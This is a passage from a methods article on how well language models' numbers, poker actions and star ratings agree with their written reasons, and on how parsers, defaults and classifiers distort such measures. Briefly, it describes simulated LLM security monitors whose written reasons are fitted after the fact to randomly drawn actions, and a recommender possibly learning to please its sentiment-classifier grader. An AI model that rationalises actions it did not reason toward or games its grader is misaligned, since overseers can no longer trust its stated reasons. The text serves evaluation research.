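| Require a match, with flat paired to keyword-free | 111 of 200 | 55.5% | 25% |
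| Require a match for directional numbers only | 86 of 150 | 57.3% | 0% |

Under the lenient policy, a model that never uses a keyword gets a perfect score, because the rule can't detect any contradictions in its texts. Using keywords less often also raises the score. If half of the texts lost their keywords at random, the number of open contradictions would fall from 17 to 8 or 9, and the score would rise to about 96%, even though the model would be no more consistent.

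The strict policy treats a text without keywords as neutral, so it counts 25 flat forecasts as matches although nobody has checked that their texts are neutral. It also penalises a model for weighing evidence on both sides, even when the forecast stays flat. Its score is the same at *t* = 10 only because the wider band removes nine matches and adds nine others, which makes the policy look more stable than it is.

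Requiring a match for directional numbers only is easier to interpret. Of the 150 forecasts that moved, 86 have a text that agrees and 17 have one that disagrees. The rule can't give the remaining 47 texts a direction, either because they have no keywords (32) or because they have both kinds (15). Counting all 47 as mismatches gives the 57.3% in the table. Counting them all as matches gives

(86 + 47) / 150 = 88.7%.

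These are the lowest and highest agreement rates possible for the 150 answers, provided that the rule classified the other 103 correctly. The 83.5% from excluding unclear cases lies between them. It is a good estimate for all 150 only if the unclear texts agree with their numbers about as often as the other texts do. That might not hold if, for example, a model writes vaguely when it has no good reason for its number.

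The policy can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model also moves 150 forecasts, and the rule assigns a direction to 140 of its texts, 112 of which agree with the numbers. If unclear cases don't count, the second model scores 80%, slightly below the first model's 83.5%. If every directional number needs a matching text, the second scores 74.7% and the first 57.3%. The second model's bounds, 74.7% and 81.3%, lie within the first model's, so these results don't show which model is more consistent.

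### Defaults in published measures

Many programs assign a default score when they can't calculate one. This is a policy choice, and its effect depends on how often the default applies to each model.

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, score the reasoning of models that can take in images, sound and video. They split the reasoning into *m* steps and measure how similar each step is in meaning to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their coherence scores is the average of these similarities:

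*S* = (*s*₁₂ + *s*₂₃ + … + *s*₍ₘ₋₁₎ₘ) / (*m* − 1).

When a piece of reasoning has only one step, there is nothing to compare and the formula would divide by zero, so the program gives it the maximum score of 1. This happened in 17 of 24,016 pieces of reasoning by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (0.07%), but in 6,151 of 37,300 by MiniCPM-o 4.5 (16.5%). A comparison of the two models' average coherence would therefore favor MiniCPM because more of its reasoning has only one step. Comparisons between question types within MiniCPM's results would also be affected, because the default applied to about 3% of its reasoning on audio questions and 20% to 22% on the other types. Ghinassi and colleagues report these counts and warn readers about them.

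*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) looks for contradictions instead. A small language model classifies each pair of consecutive sentences as a contradiction, an entailment (where the second sentence follows from the first) or neutral. The score is 1 minus the average share of contradictory pairs. This is the lenient policy again, since two unrelated sentences count as neutral and don't lower the score. A one-sentence answer automatically scores 1.

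Of the seven models tested, Phi-2 was the least accurate, with 42.6% of answers correct, but had the highest coherence score, 0.860. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate, at 78.3%, and had a coherence score of 0.836. Şenol and colleagues see this as consistent with coherence being partly independent of correctness, although they warn that a one-sentence response may contain no reasoning. A weak model that often gives very short answers would produce the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart would require counting each model's one-sentence answers or comparing the scores without them.

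The same study is strict about yes-or-no questions, where its program marks a response wrong if it finds no clear yes or no. The study also asks each question three times and measures how many of the three pairs of answers match. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored only 0.287 on this measure, which Şenol and colleagues attribute to the model often changing its judgement.

Part of the model's apparent inconsistency comes from the program failing to find a clear yes or no in some responses. Among three yes-or-no answers, at least two must be the same, so at least one of the three pairs matches and the lowest possible score is 0.333. A score of 0.287 is possible only if at least 35 of the 250 questions had a response that the program couldn't read as yes or no. The researchers limited the length of responses, so some may have ended before the answer.

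d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, checked by hand what their default was leaving out. They wanted to know how often models change their approach partway through solving a problem, and examined over a million pieces of reasoning, mostly from small models. Their program first searches for a cue such as "wait" or "hold on". If it finds none, it records "no shift". If it finds one, GPT-4o judges whether the model really changed its plan, and any invalid or uncertain judgement also becomes "no shift".

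The program found shifts in 6.31% of the texts. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro call their estimates conservative because the defaults keep false positives low. But the defaults also push the results toward one of the paper's main conclusions, that shifts are rare, so the estimates would be conservative only if the aim were to show that shifts are common.

This makes the check by hand important. People read 100 cue-free responses to maths problems from one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found no shifts. If 3% of such responses contained shifts, the probability of finding none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. The program had found shifts in only 2.65% of this model's maths responses, so there could be about twice as many as it found, though they would still be rare. The official definition of a shift also requires an explicit cue, so readers who applied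 it strictly would have ignored any change of plan without one.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.65 for the 103 clear cases. To find the chance level behind that figure, we need only the totals for each direction. The number went up in 63 cases and down in 40, while the text pointed up in 62 and down in 41. If the two were unrelated, the probability that both pointed the same way would be

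*p*ₑ = (63/103) × (62/103) + (40/103) × (41/103) = 0.523.

The same method works for policies that define agreement differently. Under the lenient policy, unrelated numbers and texts would pass 77.9% of the time, because a pair fails only when the text contains a keyword and the number indicates the opposite direction. The observed 91.5% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of 0.62. Under the strict policy, the chance level is 31.1% and kappa is 0.35. Kappa removes much of the lenient policy's advantage, but it doesn't determine which policy to use.

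Kappa does detect the model that never uses keywords. Under the lenient policy, the model's observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined, which is more accurate than a perfect score.

Chance agreement is especially high when one label is much more common than the others. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had GPT-4o label the same 500 responses with five versions of its instructions. Depending on the stage of training, the versions agreed on 98.3% to 98.8% of labels on average, but kappa was only 0.66 to 0.77. Nearly every label was "no shift", so the versions would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance.

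The chance level of agreement also depends on how many answers are possible. Şenol and colleagues point out that random yes-or-no answers match half the time, while random answers to an open arithmetic question almost never do. GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers matched at a rate of 0.531 on yes-or-no questions and 0.567 on arithmetic. If we take 0.5 as the chance level for yes-or-no questions, correcting for chance reduces that rate to (0.531 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.06, but hardly changes the arithmetic rate. A keyword rule that only distinguishes up from down will likewise have a higher chance level than one that also distinguishes large changes from small ones.

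### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts, with a row for each number direction and a column for each text direction. It has only twelve entries, and readers can use it to calculate kappa and the agreement rate under any of the four policies, which they can't do from a single percentage. The table also shows the 20 flat forecasts with one-sided texts, which are worth examining separately because their texts may give reasons that had no effect on the number.

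If there is room for only one agreement rate, it should come with its coverage and bounds. For the housing forecasts, one could write that number and text agreed in 83.5% of the clear cases, that these made up 51.5% of all answers, and that the rate for all directional forecasts was between 57.3% and 88.7%. In a comparison of models, coverage is worth giving for each one, since a default that affects few of one model's answers may affect a sixth of another's.

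Bounds this wide are not very informative, but reading some of the keyword-free texts can narrow them. Suppose people read all 32 keyword-free texts that accompany a directional forecast and find that 24 agree with the number, 2 disagree and 6 give no direction. That brings the known matches to 110 out of 150 and leaves 21 texts unresolved, so the bounds become 73.3% and 87.3%. In a larger study, reading a random sample would be enough. If 80 of 100 sampled texts agreed, the rate for all such texts would probably be within about 8 points of 80%.

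At least two readers should decide which way the text points, and they should not see the number while they do, because it could influence how they read an ambiguous sentence. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had volunteers label 20 pieces of reasoning, pairs of volunteers agreed only 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. If readers disagree that much about a text, it is safer to leave it unresolved than to assign it a direction.

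They should also read some texts with keywords, since the bounds assume that the rule classifies those correctly. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) shows how wrong this assumption can be. A keyword list marked 547 sentences as expressing certainty, but a language model classified 135 of them as hedged and 88 as neutral (41% in total). One speaker said he could be "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counted both "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty.

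## Poker agents: a large mismatch that came mostly from the parser

A parser that misreads text can make a consistent model look inconsistent. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured how often language models playing Texas Hold'em wrote that they would take one action and then took another. The mismatch rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 26.4% when a program searched the prose for the intended action, but 0.7% when the program took the action from a labelled line.

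### The game and the reference action

In Texas Hold'em, players bet on hands made from two private cards and up to five shared ones. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A player with no bet to match can check (stay in without betting).

Two numbers help with the choice. *Equity* is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand, and *pot odds* are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call:

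pot odds = call / (pot + call).

If the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.40. Leaving later bets aside, calling makes a profit over many hands if the player wins more than 40% of them.

Wang's simulator runs poker games between four copies of one model, each with a different prompt. The first copy is told only to play well, and the second to reason step by step. The third gets a description of a playing style, and the fourth gets a rule based on equity and pot odds. Wang ran 200 hands with each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, resetting every player to 10,000 chips before each hand.

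For every decision, the simulator also estimates the player's equity from 500 random deals. The reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is above them by up to 0.05, and raise if it is above them by more. The 0.05 margin acts as a neutral band, but only above the pot odds. An estimate from 500 deals can easily be off by 0.04, so the reference action is uncertain in close cases. Wang presents it as a fixed benchmark, not as the best possible play, which nobody can compute exactly for a game of this size.

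Wang then splits each decision into two steps. The first goes from the reasoning to a stated conclusion, such as "I should call", and the second goes from that conclusion to the action. The two mismatch rates for Haiku apply only to the second step.

### Two ways to find the conclusion

Under the step-by-step prompt, the model is supposed to end its reasoning with a line such as "DECISION: call" and then give its action in JSON, a machine-readable format. The explicit tag is unlikely to be misread. Wang compared reading this tag with using a phrase parser, which searches free text for wording such as "should raise" or "best to call" and keeps the last match.

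| Model | Mismatch, phrase parser | Answers the phrase parser could score | Mismatch, explicit tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not available | Not available | 1.4% |

Keeping the last match fails because players discuss actions they don't intend to take. In the invented passage "I should raise. Against a tighter opponent it would be best to call," the parser extracts "call", and if the model then raises, the program records a contradiction. Rejected arguments and hypotheticals, which also cause keyword lists to fail, are common in poker reasoning.

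Reporting bounds for the unscored answers, as for the housing forecasts, would not have exposed the problem. The parser could score 51% of Haiku's answers. It found agreement in 73.6% of those, or 37.5% of all answers, and a mismatch in the rest, or 13.5% of all answers. The bounds on the agreement rate would therefore be 37.5%, if every unscored answer were a mismatch, and 86.5%, if every one agreed. The rate according to the tag is 99.3%, well above the upper bound, because the bounds allow for answers that the parser couldn't score but not for answers that it misread.

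DeepSeek-Reasoner could not be scored from free text because its final answer contains little prose for a parser to search, although the tag is still available. DeepSeek's documentation describes separate fields for the model's reasoning and its final answer. Searching the reasoning field might not help much. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang used the phrase parser on DeepSeek-v4-pro, whose long reasoning mentions many possible actions in passing. The parser found a conclusion in only 44% of the answers and reported a mismatch in 33.3% of those, while the tag showed no mismatches.

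Haiku's two rates come from different sets of answers, which weakens the comparison. The 95% confidence interval around 26.4% runs from 20.7% to 33.1%, which implies about 190 scored answers, while the rate with the tag comes from about ten times as many. The tag may also change what the model does. A model that has just written "DECISION: call" only has to repeat the word in the next line, so a mismatch rate near zero is unsurprising. Some of the drop could be a real gain in consistency. But the phrase parser's errors are easy to see in the text, and it seems unlikely that a quarter of the untagged answers were true contradictions.

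Small models do sometimes contradict their own conclusions. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) described a "knowing-doing gap" in poker before Wang, in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasons that a three and a ten make a weak hand and that folding is best, then raises. They had GPT-4.1-mini score the consistency of reasoning and action from 0 to 2 on 20 pieces of reasoning per model, and the averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini. These scores can't be converted into a rate of contradiction, and 20 examples is a small sample. Still, a tag would also catch the Qwen2.5-3B example, so Wang's low rates may not hold for models that weak.

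### How misreading becomes mismatch

A short calculation shows how many false contradictions a parser can create. Let *c* be the share of answers in which the conclusion and the action truly agree, and *e* the chance that the parser misreads a conclusion. Suppose the only possible conclusions are call and raise, so a misread "call" always becomes "raise".

The parser reports agreement when the two agree and it reads the conclusion correctly, which happens in *c*(1 − *e*) of the answers. It also reports agreement when the two disagree and a misreading hides this, which happens in (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *e*)), or (1 − *c*)*e*, of them. Therefore

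observed agreement = *c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*e*.

With *c* = 0.993, Haiku's agreement rate according to the tag, and *e* = 0.26, this gives 0.735 + 0.002 = 0.737. The apparent mismatch is about 26%, although the true one is 0.7%. Poker has four actions instead of two, so a misreading would hide a true mismatch even less often, but that term is only 0.002 to begin with.

The error rate of 0.26 was chosen to fit the result, so it shows that misreading alone could produce the whole gap. The tag is the evidence that it mostly did. An error rate that high is not unusual for pattern matching. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well evaluation programs extract answers to multiple-choice, classification and maths questions. The best program's search patterns extracted the right answer 74.38% of the time. On one set of maths problems, three programs scored the same model, Llama3-8B-Instruct,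 at 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. A small language model that Yu and colleagues trained for the task extracted the right answer 93.42% of the time on average.

The formula also shows that misreading pulls scores towards 50%, so a usually consistent model scores too low and a usually inconsistent one too high. The difference between two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. At *e* = 0.26, a 10-point difference in true agreement rates would appear as 4.8 points.

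If *e* is known, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

*c* = (observed agreement − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version for a model that marks answers as correct or incorrect. It allows different error rates for the two kinds of answer, which matters if a parser misreads contradictory texts more often than consistent ones. The method estimates both rates from a human-labelled sample, and its confidence intervals include the uncertainty from that sample.

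The correction isn't very useful for a parser this poor. Haiku's observed agreement of 73.6% corresponds to a true rate of 89.3% if *e* is 0.20, but 99.2% if *e* is 0.26. At 0.27, the formula gives more than 100%. Even if people read 200 answers to estimate *e*, the corrected rate would still be uncertain by more than 12 points either way. Asking the model for a tag would take less work.

### Asking for a tag

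The same remedy would work for ratings and forecasts. In the housing example, the prompt could ask for a line such as "DIRECTION: up" after the justification and before the new estimate. Nearly every answer would then have a readable direction, even if its justification contains keywords for both sides or none at all.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy models lose when asked for a particular format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking for a format such as JSON caused most of the loss in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most recent closed models lost little or no accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON reduced accuracy only slightly in three open-weight models, but that forcing every word to fit the format lowered accuracy on maths problems by 1.2 to 25.3 percentage points.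 The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Asking for a single labelled line at the end of free reasoning should avoid most of the loss in either case, since *The Format Tax* found that models recover most of the lost accuracy when they reason first and format afterwards.

Reasoning models can also run out of space before they write the tag, because on some models, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, the reasoning counts towards the output limit. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' ecological decisions, length limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. The researchers fixed this by letting the models finish reasoning and then extracting the choice with a second request, which made at least 96% of responses usable on every affected model. This extraction step needs checking like any other parser.

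A tag doesn't show whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. A model could give three reasons to expect fewer house sales, then write "DIRECTION: up" and raise its estimate. The tag and the number would agree, but both would contradict the reasons.

### From the agent's numbers to its decision

To examine that step, Wang used another prompt that asks the agent for four labelled lines: its estimates of its equity and the pot odds, the rule, and its decision. The rule is the same as for the reference action, with the 0.05 margin. A program can then apply the rule to the agent's own numbers and check whether the decision follows, without interpreting any prose.

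In one answer, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly worked out that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30 and decided to call. Its action was also a call, so a check that compares the conclusion with the action would count this answer as consistent.

Wang grouped the errors, meaning decisions that differed from the reference action, by cause. For Haiku, 33.4% of the interpretable errors were misapplications like this one, where the decision didn't follow from the agent's own numbers. The rest were split fairly evenly between poor estimates of equity and borderline cases near a threshold. DeepSeek-Reasoner made 466 interpretable errors, of which 8.4% were misapplications, 51.5% came from poor estimates and 40.1% were borderline. Of all the decisions that the program could fully read, 11.3% of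 Haiku's and 3.1% of DeepSeek's were misapplications.

These shares are less certain than the result about the parser. The earlier version of the paper put misapplications at 65% of Haiku's errors and made them its main finding. DeepSeek's figures also leave out the 38% of its responses that the program couldn't fully read, in some cases because the model stopped before writing the labelled lines. Wang argues that the missing responses are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 33% and 8%, which seems fair, but DeepSeek's exact figure could change. Wang also warns that asking for labelled lines may change how a model decides.

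When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious action than the rule required in 99.5% of cases. Wang takes this as a sign that the model let a general reluctance override its arithmetic, since simple slips in comparing two numbers should go in both directions. That would follow if the rule required cautious and bold actions about equally often, but it requires a great many raises. Raising is the boldest action, so every departure from a raise counts as cautious. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are 0, and the rule taken literally requires a raise with any hand whose equity is above 0.05, even though a sensible player would often check.

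A change to the prompt gives better evidence. Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, to add no caveats about the quality of its hand, and to raise whenever the rule required it, even with a weak-looking hand. This cut the misapplication rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. If the trouble were only arithmetic, telling Haiku not to hedge should have made little difference. About half the misapplications remained, so hedging may be only part of the cause.

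The hedged answers contradict the rule the agent has just restated, but they aren't necessarily unfaithful. When Haiku writes that 0.42 is not far enough above 0.30, it may be giving its actual reason for calling. The call isn't necessarily bad poker either, because the rule ignores most of what good players consider, including their position at the table and the bets still to come.

Supplying the rule without asking for labelled lines didn't reliably bring play closer to the reference. Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions with the rule in its prompt and 61.0% when asked to reason step by step. For Gemini the figures were 49.3% and 56.9%. DeepSeek did best with the rule, at 59.9%, but the differences between its four prompts could easily be due to chance. Wang concludes that Haiku knows the rule but has trouble applying it. The prompt's wording may be part of the cause,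 however. It told agents to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds and didn't mention the 0.05 margin, so an agent could follow it exactly and still miss the reference action. It also asked for only the action, without written reasoning.

### Actions drawn separately from the text

In Wang's study, the same model wrote both the conclusion and the action. Some experiments take the action from another source, which can create mismatches that no parser could remove.

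*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) simulates groups of security monitors, most often twelve, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents meet in pairs, and each decides whether to escalate an alert to a person or dismiss it. Each agent writes an answer and a one-sentence reason, but a program draws the action at random instead of using the written answer. It draws from the probabilities that the model gave the two options at the point where it wrote its answer, after rescaling them to add up to 1 and adjusting them for temperature.

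If the adjusted probability of dismissing is 60%, the program will record "escalate" four times in ten, even when the model writes "dismiss" and gives a reason for it. If the written answer always follows the likelier option, the chance of a contradiction equals the probability of the less likely option. This chance is 5% when the model is 95% sure and close to 50% when the two options are about equally likely.

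The action contradicted the written argument in 27.2% of the 92,874 decisions where other agents could see the reasons. This is close to the rate that the phrase parser reported for Haiku, but here the contradictions are actually in the data. They show only that the model was often undecided and that the program drew its action separately. When the reasons were hidden from other agents, the rate was 3.3%, which is puzzling because the program drew those actions in the same way.

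An older mismatch also came from how researchers read the model's answer. When testing models on multiple-choice questions, they often recorded whichever option was most probable as the first word of the answer, without letting the model write anything. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared this choice with the answer the model then wrote, and for Llama2-7b-Chat the two differed in 51.4% of cases. The model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by the first word.

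Magistrali and Shani discarded every reason that contradicted the action. In 11.0% of the visible decisions, the model wrote a new reason to fit the action that the program had randomly drawn, and in 16.2% the other agents received no reason. Scoring only the reasons that the agents received would therefore show almost perfect agreement, even though the model wrote about one in eight of them to justify a random draw.

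## Star ratings and the tone of the explanation

An explainable recommender predicts how many stars, from 1 to 5, a user would give a hotel, film or restaurant, and writes a sentence explaining why. Different parts of the system can produce the rating and the sentence. In PETER, a 2021 recommender that later studies often use for comparison, one part of the network predicts the rating and another writes the sentence. They share an internal representation of the user and the item, but the part that writes the sentence never receives the predicted rating.

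### Judging coherence by hand

Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023), in *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, examined explanations that conflict with the predicted rating. PETER+, a version of the PETER model that also receives features to mention, gave one film a single star with the explanation "the cast is very good". It gave one restaurant five stars with the explanation "the parking lot is always full". The usual measures missed such conflicts because they compare the predicted rating with the user's real rating, and the generated sentence with the user's real review, but never the predicted rating with the generated sentence.

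Raczyński and colleagues call agreement between the star rating and the tone of the explanation *coherence*, and had two annotators judge it yes or no. For a rating of 1, the text had to mention only bad points, and for a 5, only good ones. For a 2 or a 4, it could add a minor point on the other side, marked by a word such as "slightly". For a 3, the annotators accepted texts that were neutral, mixed, or very mildly positive or negative, and texts that revealed no opinion. The annotators agreed on 92% of 100 trial examples, and on 96% after discussing their differences.

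They then judged 200 examples from each of three datasets. The table gives the share they found coherent for PETER+, for the real reviews, and for CER, a new version of PETER+ trained so that one could guess its rating from its text.

| Source of rating and text | Yelp (restaurants) | Amazon (films and TV) | TripAdvisor (hotels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER+ | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| CER | 68.0% | 63.5% | 89.0% |
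| Real reviews | 73.5% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

CER did better than PETER+ on all three datasets, but each figure is based on 200 examples, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

The last row is more surprising, since over a quarter of the real reviews failed. Raczyński and colleagues treat this as noise in the data, because the datasets contain single sentences that a program picked out of longer reviews. Someone who gives a film one star may still praise the cast, and that praise contradicts the rating only if it is the whole explanation. A recommender trained on such pairs learns to produce sentences that may not match the stars. On TripAdvisor, both recommenders did better than the real reviews, perhaps because they rarely predict low ratings there, so praise is nearly always suitable.

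The researchers trained a classifier on the annotators' judgements so that they could score more than a sample. A program puts the explanation after an opening that fits its rating, such as "An example of slightly negative review is", and the classifier predicts whether the result is correct. They trained ten classifiers with the same design and ran them on the same PETER+ answers for Amazon. The share classified as coherent ranged from 37% to 89%.

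The classifiers were more consistent in how they ranked the recommenders. On Yelp, all ten put CER ahead, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. On TripAdvisor, all ten put PETER+ ahead, but the annotators had put CER ahead by 6.5 points. The classifiers' agreement is weak evidence that a ranking is correct, because they learned from the same judgements and can all make the same mistake.

### Ready-made classifiers and a tolerance of one star

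Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Coherency Improved Explainable Recommendation via Large Language Model*, avoided training a new classifier by using two existing models. GPT-4o received the rating, the text and some guidelines, and answered yes or no. The other model was a public sentiment classifier that reads a product review and guesses its stars. If *y* is the recommender's rating and *ŷ* the classifier's, the pair counts as coherent when

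|*y* − *ŷ*| ≤ 1.

A sentiment classifier has clear advantages over a keyword list. It assigns stars to every text, so coverage is 100%, and it may recognise a complaint that contains no obviously negative word. But it makes extraction errors too. Spark NLP's *BERT Sequence Classification Multilingual Sentiment* (2021) gives its accuracy on 5,000 English product reviews: it matched the reviewer's stars exactly for 67% and came within one star for 95%. A rule that required an exact match could therefore fail about a third of perfectly coherent answers. (Some of these errors may be the reviewers' own, when their words didn't fit their stars. The explanations here are also much shorter than most reviews, so the accuracy may differ.)

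Liu and colleagues' recommender, CIER, uses the language model Llama 2. It predicts the rating first and then writes the text with that rating as an input. They also tested a version that hides the rating from the writing step. These are the results for Yelp:

| Recommender | GPT-4o | Classifier, within one star | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER | 87.2% | 69.2% | 62.0% |
| CER | 88.8% | 70.1% | 65.6% |
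| CIER, rating hidden | 87.0% | 69.8% | 69.5% |
| CIER | 90.2% | 70.6% | 73.5% |

All three methods ranked CIER first, but most of their other results differed. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for PETER's answers was 25 percentage points higher than people's. CIER led PETER by 11.5 points in the annotators' judgments and by 1.4 in the classifier's. The annotators judged only 100 examples per dataset, so some of their larger gap may be chance. On Amazon, giving the writing step the rating raised the annotators' score from 60.5% to 74.0%, as expected when the text can be based on the rating.

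### What a constant text would score

Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, object that a tolerance of one star is too lenient when most ratings are positive. Their figures for the same three datasets show how lenient it is. On TripAdvisor, for every negative rating (1 or 2 stars) there are 3.1 neutral ones (3 stars) and 14.7 positive ones (4 or 5 stars). Suppose a recommender explained every rating with the same sentence, which the classifier read as four stars. That sentence is within one star of a 3, a 4 or a 5, so it would be coherent with

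(14.7 + 3.1) / (14.7 + 3.1 + 1) = 94.7%

of the ratings. The same calculation gives 86.7% for Yelp and 85.9% for Amazon. CIER's scores from the classifier were 82.2%, 70.6% and 77.6%, so a sentence that ignored the rating completely would have beaten it on all three. The calculation uses the ratings that users gave, whereas Liu and colleagues compared texts with predicted ratings. If recommenders seldom predict low ratings, the constant sentence would do even better.

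Real recommenders often repeat the same sentences. Sani and colleagues found that on TripAdvisor, PETER produced only 8 different sentences per 100 explanations, compared with 30 for CIER and 98 for human reviewers. One common sentence was "The pool is nice".

Correcting for chance would give the constant sentence a score of 0. A simpler safeguard is to report results for low ratings separately, since the sentence would fail for every 1- and 2-star rating.

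Sani and colleagues plot the tone of each explanation against the predicted rating instead of computing a single score. Their own system, FIRE, first predicts whether the user's view will be positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4.1 mini then writes an explanation from the factors that most influenced the prediction. Another classifier scores each explanation's tone from 0 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive). FIRE's explanations scored near 0 for negative predictions and near 1 for positive ones, while the tone of the other recommenders' explanations often didn't match the predicted rating.

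A plot shows failures at low ratings even when they are rare. But FIRE's good result is partly due to its prompt, which specifies the sentiment GPT-4.1 mini should express.

### Scoring the size of the gap

Pan and Wei (2026), in *Curr-RLCER*, give partial credit instead of a yes or a no. Let *r*₁ be the predicted rating and *r*₂ the rating that a reader or a classifier infers from the text. Then

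coherence = 1 − |*r*₁ − *r*₂| / 4,

where 4 is the largest possible gap. A five-star rating scores 1 with a five-star text, 0.75 with a four-star text and 0 with a one-star text. An average of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret. Every text might be one star off, which hardly matters, or a quarter of the texts might flatly contradict their ratings while the rest match.

A rating and a text can also be wrong in the same way. If a user hated a product, and the recommender predicts five stars and writes a rave, coherence is 1. Pan and Wei therefore add a measure of accuracy, which compares both parts with the user's true rating *r*₀:

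accuracy = ½ × [(1 − |*r*₀ − *r*₁| / 4) + (1 − |*r*₀ − *r*₂| / 4)].

Their combined score is the average of coherence and accuracy. Here are four invented cases:

| True rating | Predicted rating | Rating read from text | Coherence | Accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

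The third recommender is wrong about everything, yet its score is twice that of the fourth, which predicted the rating perfectly. The combined score may be useful to a shop, but it mixes two separate properties. Only the coherence column shows whether the number and the text agree.

The results that Pan and Wei present as coherence appear to be combined scores, because two of them are labeled that way elsewhere in the paper. On baby products, their recommender scored 0.92 according to a sentiment classifier, and the best of the others scored 0.81. Some of this lead comes from more accurate predicted ratings, which were off by 0.33 stars on average, compared with 0.80 for PETER. The combined score divides this error by 4 and gives it a weight of one quarter, so the difference in error accounts for (0.80 − 0.33) / 16, or about 0.03, of the lead.

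The training rewarded texts that a sentiment classifier rated close to the true rating, and the evaluation seems to use the same classifier. The recommender could therefore have learned to write texts that score well with the classifier but are no more coherent to a human reader. Ratings from five people are evidence against this. They also put the recommender's lead over the next-best one at about 0.11 on baby products, and they showed a larger lead than the classifier did on sports goods and clothing.

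Without the coherence reward, the combined score on baby products fell from 0.92 to 0.83, although the predicted ratings were about as accurate as before. The prompt's instruction to "explain why the user would enjoy this item" makes little sense for a product the user would give one star, which may explain part of the problem the reward had to fix. The rating comes from a separate prompt, so any agreement between the rating and the explanation comes from training and shared information about the user and the product.

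An explanation with the right tone can still get the facts wrong. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) tested six recommenders, including PETER and CER, and found that the reference explanations often did not support their statements and sometimes contradicted them.

### Three-star explanations

FIRE's texts for neutral predictions received widely varying tone scores. One combines praise for a restaurant's comfortable seating and pleasant environment with a warning that the portions and value may disappoint. A keyword rule would classify this as a conflict case, but most people would find it a sensible reason for three stars. It's not obvious what tone score the text should get, since 0.5 could also mean that the classifier is uncertain.

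Texts without an opinion are harder still. Sani and colleagues quote one that CIER wrote for a restaurant: "we ordered the drunken noodles and pad thai". Under the rules of the 2023 study, annotators would accept this text only with a rating of 3. A star classifier has to give it a star rating, and that rating would not show that the text contained no opinion.

The other measures also make it easier for a 3 to agree with its text. With a tolerance of one star, a 3 agrees with texts of two, three or four stars, but a 5 agrees only with texts of four or five. If each star rating were equally likely for the texts, 60% of threes would pass and 40% of fives. Under Pan and Wei's formula, a 3 can never score below 0.5, because no text is more than two stars away. A recommender could therefore raise its coherence by predicting 3 more often, without writing better explanations.

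### Which rating is the model's answer?

A language model can also give a cautious 3 out of 5 when its words are more favourable. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had models play the participants in 57 surveys about personal care products. The 9,300 real participants had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a product. Each model received a participant's details, such as age and income, and answered with either a number or a short text.

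The researchers turned each text into a rating in two ways. In one, the same model rated the text in a separate request. In the other, called semantic similarity rating, a program compared the text with five reference statements, one for each rating. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, measured how similar they were in meaning. If *s*ᵣ is the similarity to the statement for rating *r*, and *s*ₘᵢₙ the lowest of the five, the probability of rating *r* is

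*p*(*r*) = (*s*ᵣ − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / Σₖ(*s*ₖ − *s*ₘᵢₙ).

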